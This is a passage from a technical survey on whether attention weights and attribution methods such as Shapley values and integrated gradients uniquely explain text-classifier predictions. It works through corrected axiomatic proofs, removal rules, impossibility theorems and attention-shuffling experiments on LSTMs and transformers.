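Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared sixteen attribution methods on five classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The best version of their method, which uses attention weights multiplied by their gradients as capacities, came first on every dataset but Yelp. On IMDB its average fall was 0.498, compared with 0.371 for the best method from other researchers. The version with plain attention weights as capacities used the same penalty to make the flow unique, but it scored 0.313 on IMDB, the lowest of the sixteen. The improvement therefore seems to come from the gradients, and making an attribution unique did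 not by itself make it good at finding the tokens that most affect the prediction.

### When the actual weights are available

Non-uniqueness is an obstacle to inferring attention weights from outputs, but an analyst with access to the network can read the weights directly. The proofs matter more for what people conclude from the weights. Naim and Asher argue that non-identifiable weights rule out explanations of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have differed". This is true of changes within the null space, because every later layer receives exactly the same vectors, but other changes can affect the output. In the four-token example, raising the first weight from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowering each of the other three by a third of that increase changes the output from 1.15 to 1.25. Because the prediction depends on only some features of the weights, an explanation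 that cites them has to specify how they would change.

The proofs also take one text at a time and treat its hidden states as fixed. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the outputs for many well-chosen inputs can reveal the matrix W that generates the attention scores in a model with one attention head and a scalar output. In this model, a vector v generates the token scores. A one-token input gives all its weight to that token, so the output is the token's score, and d such inputs reveal all d components of v. With two tokens, the attention weight is a sigmoid of the difference between their attention scores. By inverting the sigmoid, the analyst gets one linear equation for the entries of W from each output. After another d² inputs, the analyst knows W and can calculate the attention weights for any text. If d is 64, this takes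 4,160 inputs in total.

When a model has several heads, its outputs don't always determine each head individually. Two heads with the same W always assign the same weights, so only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and drop any whose v vectors cancel out. They prove that the scalar outputs for all three-token inputs determine the remaining heads. This doesn't contradict Brunner and colleagues, who asked what can be inferred from one head's output on one text. But the inputs in both newer proofs can be arbitrary vectors, whereas a text classifier normally accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

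Depth makes recovery harder in practice, even where it is possible in theory. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studied stacks of single-head attention layers with nothing between them. Outside special cases, the complete input-output function determines every layer's score matrix, expressed in terms of the original inputs. One special case is a layer that makes all the token vectors identical. The attention weights in later layers then have no effect on the output, so no choice of inputs can reveal their score matrices. Even without such a collapse, the score matrices of later layers can be hard to detect from the output. In a four-layer stack with ordinary exponential weights, the last score matrix does not affect the output's derivatives at the zero input below the 55th order.

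## Axioms that select one attribution, and what they leave open

Axiomatic methods choose among the many attributions that fit the same output by listing properties a reasonable attribution should have and proving that only one attribution has them all. The best-known results support Shapley values and integrated gradients. Both original proofs contained errors, and even the corrected versions apply only after the analyst decides what it means for a token to be absent.

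### Dividing the credit for "not good"

Suppose a classifier's log odds are 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". An analyst can add the words one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, but the scores then depend on which word is added first.

| Rule | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" first | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Add "good" first | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
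| Average of both orders (Shapley) | −1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Leave-one-out | −2.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The outputs for the separate words add up to 0.8, but the phrase gives −1, so the combination accounts for −1.8. Whichever word is added second gets all of it. Shapley values split it equally. Leave-one-out scores count it twice, once for each word, which is why they don't sum to −1. The four outputs don't show which word the −1.8 belongs to. "Not" reverses the meaning of "good", but it has little effect without a word to reverse.

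For a text of n tokens, let v(S) be the output when only the tokens in the set S are present. The Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. An exact calculation for an arbitrary classifier needs the outputs on all 2ⁿ subsets, so for longer texts software samples them, which makes the scores vary from run to run.

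### The axioms behind Shapley values

The classic theorem uses four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** another name for completeness, here with the empty text as the baseline.
- **Dummy:** a token that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens with interchangeable effects get equal scores.
- **Linearity:** if a classifier's output is a weighted sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

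The proof in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) breaks v into blocks. Each block has its own set T of tokens, and equals 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Tokens outside T never affect the block, so they get zero. Tokens inside T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Any v with an output of zero for the empty text is a weighted sum of blocks in exactly one way, so linearity fixes its scores too. In the example, the weights are −0.2 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1.8 for the pair. The symmetry axiom splits the −1.8 equally, so "not" gets −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1 and "good" gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

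Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP, their widely used version of Shapley values, with three axioms. They required completeness, a score of zero for features missing from the input ("missingness"), and that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution doesn't fall in any context, its score doesn't fall either ("consistency"). They believed that consistency made symmetry redundant. Van Batenburg (2025) disproved this with a counterexample in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. An attribution that adds the features in one fixed order, and scores each by how much the output changes when it is added, satisfies all three axioms. If two interchangeable features each give an output of 1 alone and 3 together, the first one added scores 1 and the second scores 2.

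Always adding the words of "not good" from left to right, which gives −0.2 and −0.8, therefore satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms, just as Shapley values do. The tokens of a 19-token sentence can be added in more than 10¹⁷ orders. Van Batenburg's corrected theorem restores symmetry as a fourth axiom and restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. The thesis also corrects the weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula, which can produce scores that add up to the wrong total. The Shapley values themselves stay the same, but users have to accept a separate assumption that all orders should be treated equally.

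### Integrated gradients and their corrected proofs

For an output F, integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

For text, each xᵢ is one component of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum over its components. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, although they acknowledge that this baseline isn't a valid text. They found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral to within 5%, which takes far less computation than exact Shapley values.

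The line used by integrated gradients passes through inputs that no text produces, and the outputs there affect the scores. Suppose the classifier gives the same four outputs as before when zero embeddings replace missing words. Let a and b be the factors, between 0 and 1, that scale the embeddings of "not" and "good". If the output is −0.2a + b − 1.8ab, integrated gradients match the Shapley values, −1.1 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". If it is −0.2a + b − 1.8a²b, the outputs for the empty text, each word alone and the phrase are unchanged, but the scores become −1.4 and 0.4.

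Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines.

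Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the first claim is false if it refers to paths that never double back, as they think it must. The claim relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Adding a word can lower a classifier's output, so its attributions must allow negative scores, and the axioms then no longer exclude paths that double back. For example, an analyst could add "not", add "good", remove "not", remove "good" and then add both again in the same order, crediting each word with every change it causes. "Not" ends up with −0.2 + 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 and "good" with −0.8 − 1 − 0.8 = −2.6. These still sum to −1, and each extra round of adding and removing the words moves another 1.8 from "good" to "not".

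To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may get a negative score if moving the inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone paths, which never double back. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both belong to this family. Shapley values average the n! paths that switch on one input at a time. Changing the weights on the two orders alone can give "not" any score from −2 to −0.2.

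The second claim also failed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, credit Lerma and Lucas with finding other paths that satisfy the symmetry condition. These paths follow the straight line when two inputs have the same value and the same baseline, and deviate from it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. This requirement is easy to justify for a temperature but harder to interpret for one component of an embedding.

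They also proved uniqueness among all baseline methods, using an axiom called symmetric monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the output is never more sensitive to one input than to another between the baseline and the actual text, the first input cannot get a higher score per unit of change. The table lists the main corrected results.

| What the axioms single out | Axioms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry | *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* |
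| Shapley values | Completeness, missingness, restricted consistency, restricted symmetry | van Batenburg |
| Averages of monotone paths | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Lundstrom and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, among monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |
| Integrated gradients, among all baseline methods for smooth models | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |

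So each of two methods is the only attribution that satisfies its own set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest choosing the one whose axioms suit the application.

### What counts as an absent word

Every result in the table takes a baseline or a set of outputs as given. Lundberg and Lee say theirs holds "for a given simplified input mapping", a rule for turning each subset of features into an input the model can process. For text, the rule might be to delete the missing words, replace them with a mask token, or fill the gaps with words predicted by a language model and average the classifier's outputs. The table applies the Shapley formula to invented outputs for one classifier under each rule.

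| Removal rule | Neither word | "not" only | "good" only | Both | Shapley, "not" | Shapley, "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Resample | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.35 | 0.15 |

In each row, exactly one set of scores satisfies the axioms, but "good" counts toward a positive verdict in two rows and against it in the other. The scores also add up to different totals because the output with neither word present differs between rows.

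Shapley values also depend on the scale of the output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of a feature's Shapley value, and which feature was most important, could change depending on whether they explained the same model's probability, log odds or final decision. Two tokens are enough to reverse a sign. If the log odds are 0 for the empty text, 2 for the first token alone, 5 for the second alone and −2 for both, the second token's Shapley value is 0.5 in log odds but −0.13 in probability.

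Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of defining absence and concluded that the differences between them make the uniqueness result "meaningless". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using one of these ways, which averages the model's output over data that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a model that outputs y² and does not use a second feature, x. In their data, x is 5 only in one rare case where y is also 5. Because x = 5 implies y = 5, each feature gets 11.25, half of the rise from the average output of 2.5 to 25. In a text classifier, a word that doesn't affect the output could get credit in the same way because it usually appears alongside a decisive one.

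Their preferred alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces absent features with fixed baseline values and always assigns zero to a feature the model doesn't use, which makes it better for describing what a model computes. But it requires a baseline, and it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur in real data.

Input Marginalization, a leave-one-out method from 2020, is meant to avoid such unnatural inputs in text. It uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word, then averages the classifier's predictions over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this method. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT predicted "stepping" with probability 0.98, so nearly all the weight went to the original sentence and the word's score was close to zero. The score stayed near zero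 even when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times. Replacing words realistically can therefore deny credit to words that the classifier uses, just as averaging over realistic data can give credit to words that it ignores.

Pham and colleagues also showed that tests of attributions can favour one removal rule. They removed the highest-scoring words one at a time, up to 20% of each text, and measured the area under the predicted-probability curve. A smaller area is supposed to indicate better attributions.

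| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input Marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, each method ranks first when the test removes words the same way the method does. Pham and colleagues then retrained the SST-2 classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, so that it could adapt to the gaps. Only one of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it favoured simple deletion. Realistic replacements improved results for LIME, which removes many words at once, in most retraining tests, but did not bring its scores closer to human annotations.

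### Enough words instead of shares

All the attributions above except leave-one-out scores divide the output into shares. A different kind of explanation, the minimal sufficient subset, is a set of tokens that produces the same prediction on its own and contains no smaller set that does. For "not good" it is both words, because neither word alone gives −1.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets can disagree about which words matter, even when the model is transparent. Its example is a sentiment model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise, the model returns 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 for anything else. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9 and the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley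 values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times the value of "very", although the output would still be 0.9 without "nice", because Shapley values also count subsets of the review where "very" or "good" is missing, and there "nice" can raise the output.

The right choice between these depends on the question. The sufficient subset describes what triggered the prediction on the full text, while Shapley values also reflect how the model would behave with words missing. The subset shows that "nice" is redundant, which the Shapley values alone do not. But sufficient subsets can omit evidence the model used. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up scores for different aspects of a beer. For a review with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it returns 1, and the minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance". The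 subset leaves out the good smell and the bad taste because their scores cancel out.

Shapley values can also be misleading when removing some words changes how the model links the others. A third model scores only the smell and links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly links "peculiar" to the smell and returns −0.3. The Shapley values are 0.26 for "Tastes" but only −0.13 for "peculiar", because the model links "horrible" to the smell when "Tastes" is removed.

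Sufficient subsets may not be unique either. For "Tastes good, refreshing", a model that scores taste needs "Tastes" plus either of the other words, so there are two minimal subsets. Many programs that search for such subsets return only one. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing users both kinds of explanation, since together they can separate redundant words from necessary ones.

### When attributions predict no better than guessing

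People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can support such predictions. Their version of linearity requires only that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

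They framed the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for example that it rises or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

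specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave differently:

1. Choose any behaviour near the feature's current value, and any score.
2. Take a model that depends on this feature alone. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the model's output at the current value minus its average output over the baseline.
3. Change the model's output away from the current value until that average produces the chosen score. The behaviour nearby stays the same.

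A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions. The construction assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models contains functions that follow any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal their behaviour. Transformers might be another exception, since they provably cannot represent models that add up one score per token.

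The same problem can arise with whole words. In the "not good" example, "good" has a Shapley value of 0.1, yet deleting it raises the log odds from −1 to −0.2. A second classifier could give log odds of 0 for the empty text, −3 for "not", −1.8 for "good" and −1 for "not good". Its Shapley values are also −1.1 and 0.1, but deleting "good" lowers the log odds from −1 to −3. A user who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting "good" would raise or lower the log odds.

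The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work well for the models people actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of simple one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient. They proved that, under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has a different sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test examples per network, they compared the attributions with what happened when they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range. The first task was to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it. The second was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than it did for 80% of other features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost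 all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were about as poor on images.

Five of the datasets were tables, with subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were collections of images, so none contained text. The theorem assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, as tokens have. But a user can't increase a word by 10%, and questions about text usually concern deleting or replacing words. The experiments therefore indicate little about how often attributions would mislead users of a text classifier.

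Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the user can try random values nearby and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, a search of n random values within a distance δ never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least ε with probability

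1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of such changes takes about 20,000 queries for ten features.

The simplest questions about a text classifier take far fewer runs to answer. Deleting each token of a 19-token sentence takes 19 extra runs, and deleting every pair takes another 171. These runs would distinguish the two "not good" classifiers, but the user still has to choose whether to delete, mask or replace the tokens.

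## Experiments that change attention in one text at a time

Deleting a word changes the input and everything the network computes from it. Another way to test a heat map is to hold the text and its hidden states fixed and replace only the attention weights. Jain and Wallace popularized this kind of test in 2019, when most text classifiers with an attention layer were recurrent networks. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true in their experiments.

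Jain and Wallace's main model had an attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM. The LSTM reads the text forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at each word can include information from the whole text. They trained such networks on seven two-class datasets, on question answering, and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

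### Comparing attention with gradients and deletions

For every test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention, by gradients calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and by leave-one-out scores. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for the two classes of each dataset.

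| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Tweets (adverse drug reactions) | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
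| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The LSTM's 0.37 on IMDB means that attention and gradients order about 68% of word pairs the same way, while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed more with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

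The last column comes from a simpler network whose encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. Its correlations are much higher, and Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's correlations are low because its hidden states mix information from different words. But part of the difference follows from the algebra, because when the attention weights are held fixed and the encoder doesn't mix words, words with large weights tend to have large gradients.

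Better evidence for their suspicion comes from *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021), which measured the importance of hidden states as well as words. In the paper's LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.36 for words, but 0.77 to 0.80 for hidden states. So attention was a reasonable guide to which hidden states mattered, and the error came from treating each hidden state as if it were the word at the same position.

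Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They put the most heavily weighted hidden state from each text in one group, the second most heavily weighted in another, and so on, then estimated how much information each group carried about the outputs. For LSTMs with the type of attention in Jain and Wallace's main results, groups with higher weights nearly always carried more information, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. This pattern holds across a whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted position in any one text is the most informative.

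Kendall's τ also probably makes the results look worse than they are, because it counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in which neither word matters and the order is mostly noise. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few words with large values. They found average correlations between attention and gradients in ordinary LSTMs of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem, but replied that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That supports their claim that attention agrees less well with these two measures than they do with each other, but it doesn't show that attention's agreement with them is poor in absolute terms.

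### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace's second set of experiments changed the attention weights and left the hidden states alone. First, they randomly shuffled each text's weights among its tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Shuffling nearly equal weights can't change the prediction much, so they compared this median with the largest original weight. In many texts, the prediction barely changed even though one token had originally held most of the weight.

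In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the shuffling on similar recurrent networks. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on AG News, 1.7 on SST, 5.1 on IMDB and 7.8 on Yelp reviews. They also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words in a sample of IMDB reviews were relevant to the prediction. After shuffling, the annotators judged the words relevant in only 12% of cases, but the classifier was still right in 84%, down from 91% with its original weights.

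### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling tries arbitrary alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would preserve the prediction. For each text, an optimiser looked for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximised

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + [1/(k(k − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾),

where α is the original set and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives. A heavy penalty applied whenever the total variation distance between the new and original predictions exceeded 0.01. Jain and Wallace then recorded the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within this limit.

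The divergence reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no token has any weight in both sets. On most datasets, many texts came close to this maximum. When a token had a large original weight, very different alternatives were only slightly harder to find.

The best-known case is the film review in which the optimiser moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output. But the LSTM also processes the text backwards, so the hidden state at "was" could contain information about "waste", which comes later in the review. The altered heat map may therefore show another position where the network stored the same evidence. Deleting "waste" would test this, which changing the weights cannot do.

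When the classifier is confident, attention can change even more while the output stays within the 0.01 limit. Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the search on a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which the classifier scored above 0.998. The search put all the attention weight on one apparently arbitrary token.

### Why so many weights give the same prediction

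In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) examined what networks like Jain and Wallace's predict when one hidden state gets all the attention. In a sample sentence from SST, most positions, even those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full text. If only the important words carried evidence, most positions would have given a probability near 0.5.

They then trained networks with a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding, which discourages the LSTM from spreading information across positions. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. The single-state probability is the average probability of the predicted class when one hidden state gets all the attention, counting only texts that the classifier gets right. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The datasets are ordered from shortest to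 longest texts.

| Dataset | Single-state probability, ordinary | F1 lost by shuffling, ordinary | Single-state probability, with penalty | F1 lost by shuffling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 | 5.0 | 0.59 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 0.89 | 3.9 | 0.62 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.81 | 14.1 | 0.58 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 0.63 | 13.4 | 0.53 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 0.57 | 22.4 | 0.53 | 27.6 |

The penalty lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points with the original weights, but it made shuffling more damaging on every dataset. In the ordinary network on AG News, it hardly matters where the attention goes, because an average position gives a probability of 0.89.

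These results support Mohankumar and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that attention weights matter less when the hidden states are similar. They also found that, on Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11% of the tokens. With more diverse hidden states, the share fell to 3.1%. The ordinary LSTM may give punctuation so much attention because the hidden state at a comma or full stop summarises the surrounding text, so the network can use it even though the mark itself doesn't describe the restaurant.

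Adding layers gives the network more opportunities to mix information and seems to strengthen the effect. In Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary networks, shuffling lowered F1 on IMDB by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They describe these tests as preliminary.

Shuffling the attention weights generally changed the output more on longer texts, even though longer texts have more sets of weights that preserve the output. If a long document has only a few informative positions, a random shuffle usually moves the large weights away from them.

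### The diabetes cases

Hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were the clearest exception to Jain and Wallace's findings. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions for these summaries considerably, and even the targeted search found only alternatives similar to the original weights. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights.

If a few decisive tokens indicate diabetes, as Jain and Wallace suspected, moving attention away from them removes the evidence for a positive prediction. A negative prediction requires no such token, so attention can go almost anywhere in a summary that doesn't contain one. Tutek and Šnajder's results fit this explanation. Every change they made to the attention weights on this dataset, including making them all equal, reduced F1 to zero, meaning the classifier no longer correctly identified any positive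 cases.

The exception also shows a limit of the similarity explanation. The LSTM's hidden states for these summaries were, on average, almost as similar to one another as those for IMDB reviews. But in a text of nearly 2,000 tokens, a few very different states barely affect the average, and the prediction may depend on those states.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing. They objected to the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from the replaced weights, for two reasons.

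**The search set attention weights directly instead of computing them with the network's parameters.** A trained network calculates its attention weights for each text using parameters it learned together with its other layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that replacing the weights by hand removes the link between text and weights, which was the reason for treating attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the network's attention parameters might make the alternative weights very unlikely.

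For a single text, however, the parameters may not restrict the attention weights much. Suppose the attention scores are dot products of the hidden states with one learned vector, as in the simple model that scored "slow start, superb ending". If the hidden states have 256 components, a 179-token review gives 179 linear equations in 256 unknowns, the components of that vector. As long as the hidden states are linearly independent, then for any chosen set of positive weights, some vector produces them. But the same vector would also change the weights for every other review, and probably many of the predictions. The objection therefore applies most strongly to searching separately for each text.

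**A second explanation does not refute the first.** A binary classifier reduces about 179 token scalars to one, so Wiegreffe and Pinter expected that other attention weights could give the same output. But the trained network used one particular set, and they still regard that set as an explanation.

Whether this answers Jain and Wallace depends on what the heat map is meant to show. If it is meant to show how the network combined its hidden states, the original weights are correct and the substitutes describe a calculation that never took place. If it is meant to show that the network would have given a different output with different attention weights, a single set of substitutes that gives the same output refutes it. Jain and Wallace were mainly concerned with the second meaning. They also considered that several explanations might each be sufficient, and thought that a model should then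 highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with Jain and Wallace that if a network can produce the same prediction with very different attention weights, attention alone does not explain how its inputs lead to its outputs. But they think an explanation need not be unique for users who only want a plausible justification. Testing plausibility requires human judges, and Jain and Wallace did not use any.

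Recent summaries of the dispute draw conclusions of different strength. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights, which the experiments support. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "multiple attention patterns can implement the same computation". The experiments established only that different weights can lead to the same output, and averaging different hidden states is a different computation even if the result is equal.

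### Pairs of texts

Attention seems to matter much more when a network has to compare two texts. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a recurrent network on SNLI, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 34.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. On the simplest of three question-answering tasks, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. They argue that attention can explain predictions in paired tasks but not in single-text classifiers, because there it works only as a gate that controls how much of each hidden state passes through.

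Their equations suggest a simpler reason for the difference. In the SNLI network, the final layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Shuffling them therefore removes almost all information about the second sentence. A network trained with equal weights also scored only 33.9%, as expected if it could not use the second sentence. So the attention weights were necessary for these tasks, but a heat map of them does not necessarily identify the words responsible for the answer.

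### Tests on transformers

These experiments are harder to repeat on transformers because every layer uses attention, so changing the weights in one layer also changes the hidden states in the layers above it. Jain and Wallace could keep the hidden states fixed. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention in a growing number of layers of BERT models trained for particular tasks, and performance fell substantially, even on single texts. This shows that BERT depends on its attention weights, but it doesn't rule out carefully chosen alternatives that preserve a prediction.

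Meister and colleagues stayed closer to the original design, training small two-layer, single-head transformers on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets. Attention agreed with gradients better than in their LSTMs, with τ values of 0.67 on IMDB, 0.72 on SST and 0.54 on 20 Newsgroups. It agreed much less with leave-one-out scores, at 0.20, 0.33 and 0.05. A researcher using only gradients would therefore have judged attention much more favourably than one using only leave-one-out scores.

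They also kept a trained transformer's parameters fixed while optimising its attention to diverge from the original. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 89% to 71% at an average divergence of 0.62. On SST, it fell only from 79% to 76% at a divergence of 0.57. The procedure balanced divergence against changes in the predictions, without Jain and Wallace's strict limit of 0.01 on those changes, so the lost accuracy doesn't rule out different attention weights that would have given nearly the same predictions. It does suggest that a large shift in attention can reduce a transformer's accuracy when its parameters stay fixed.

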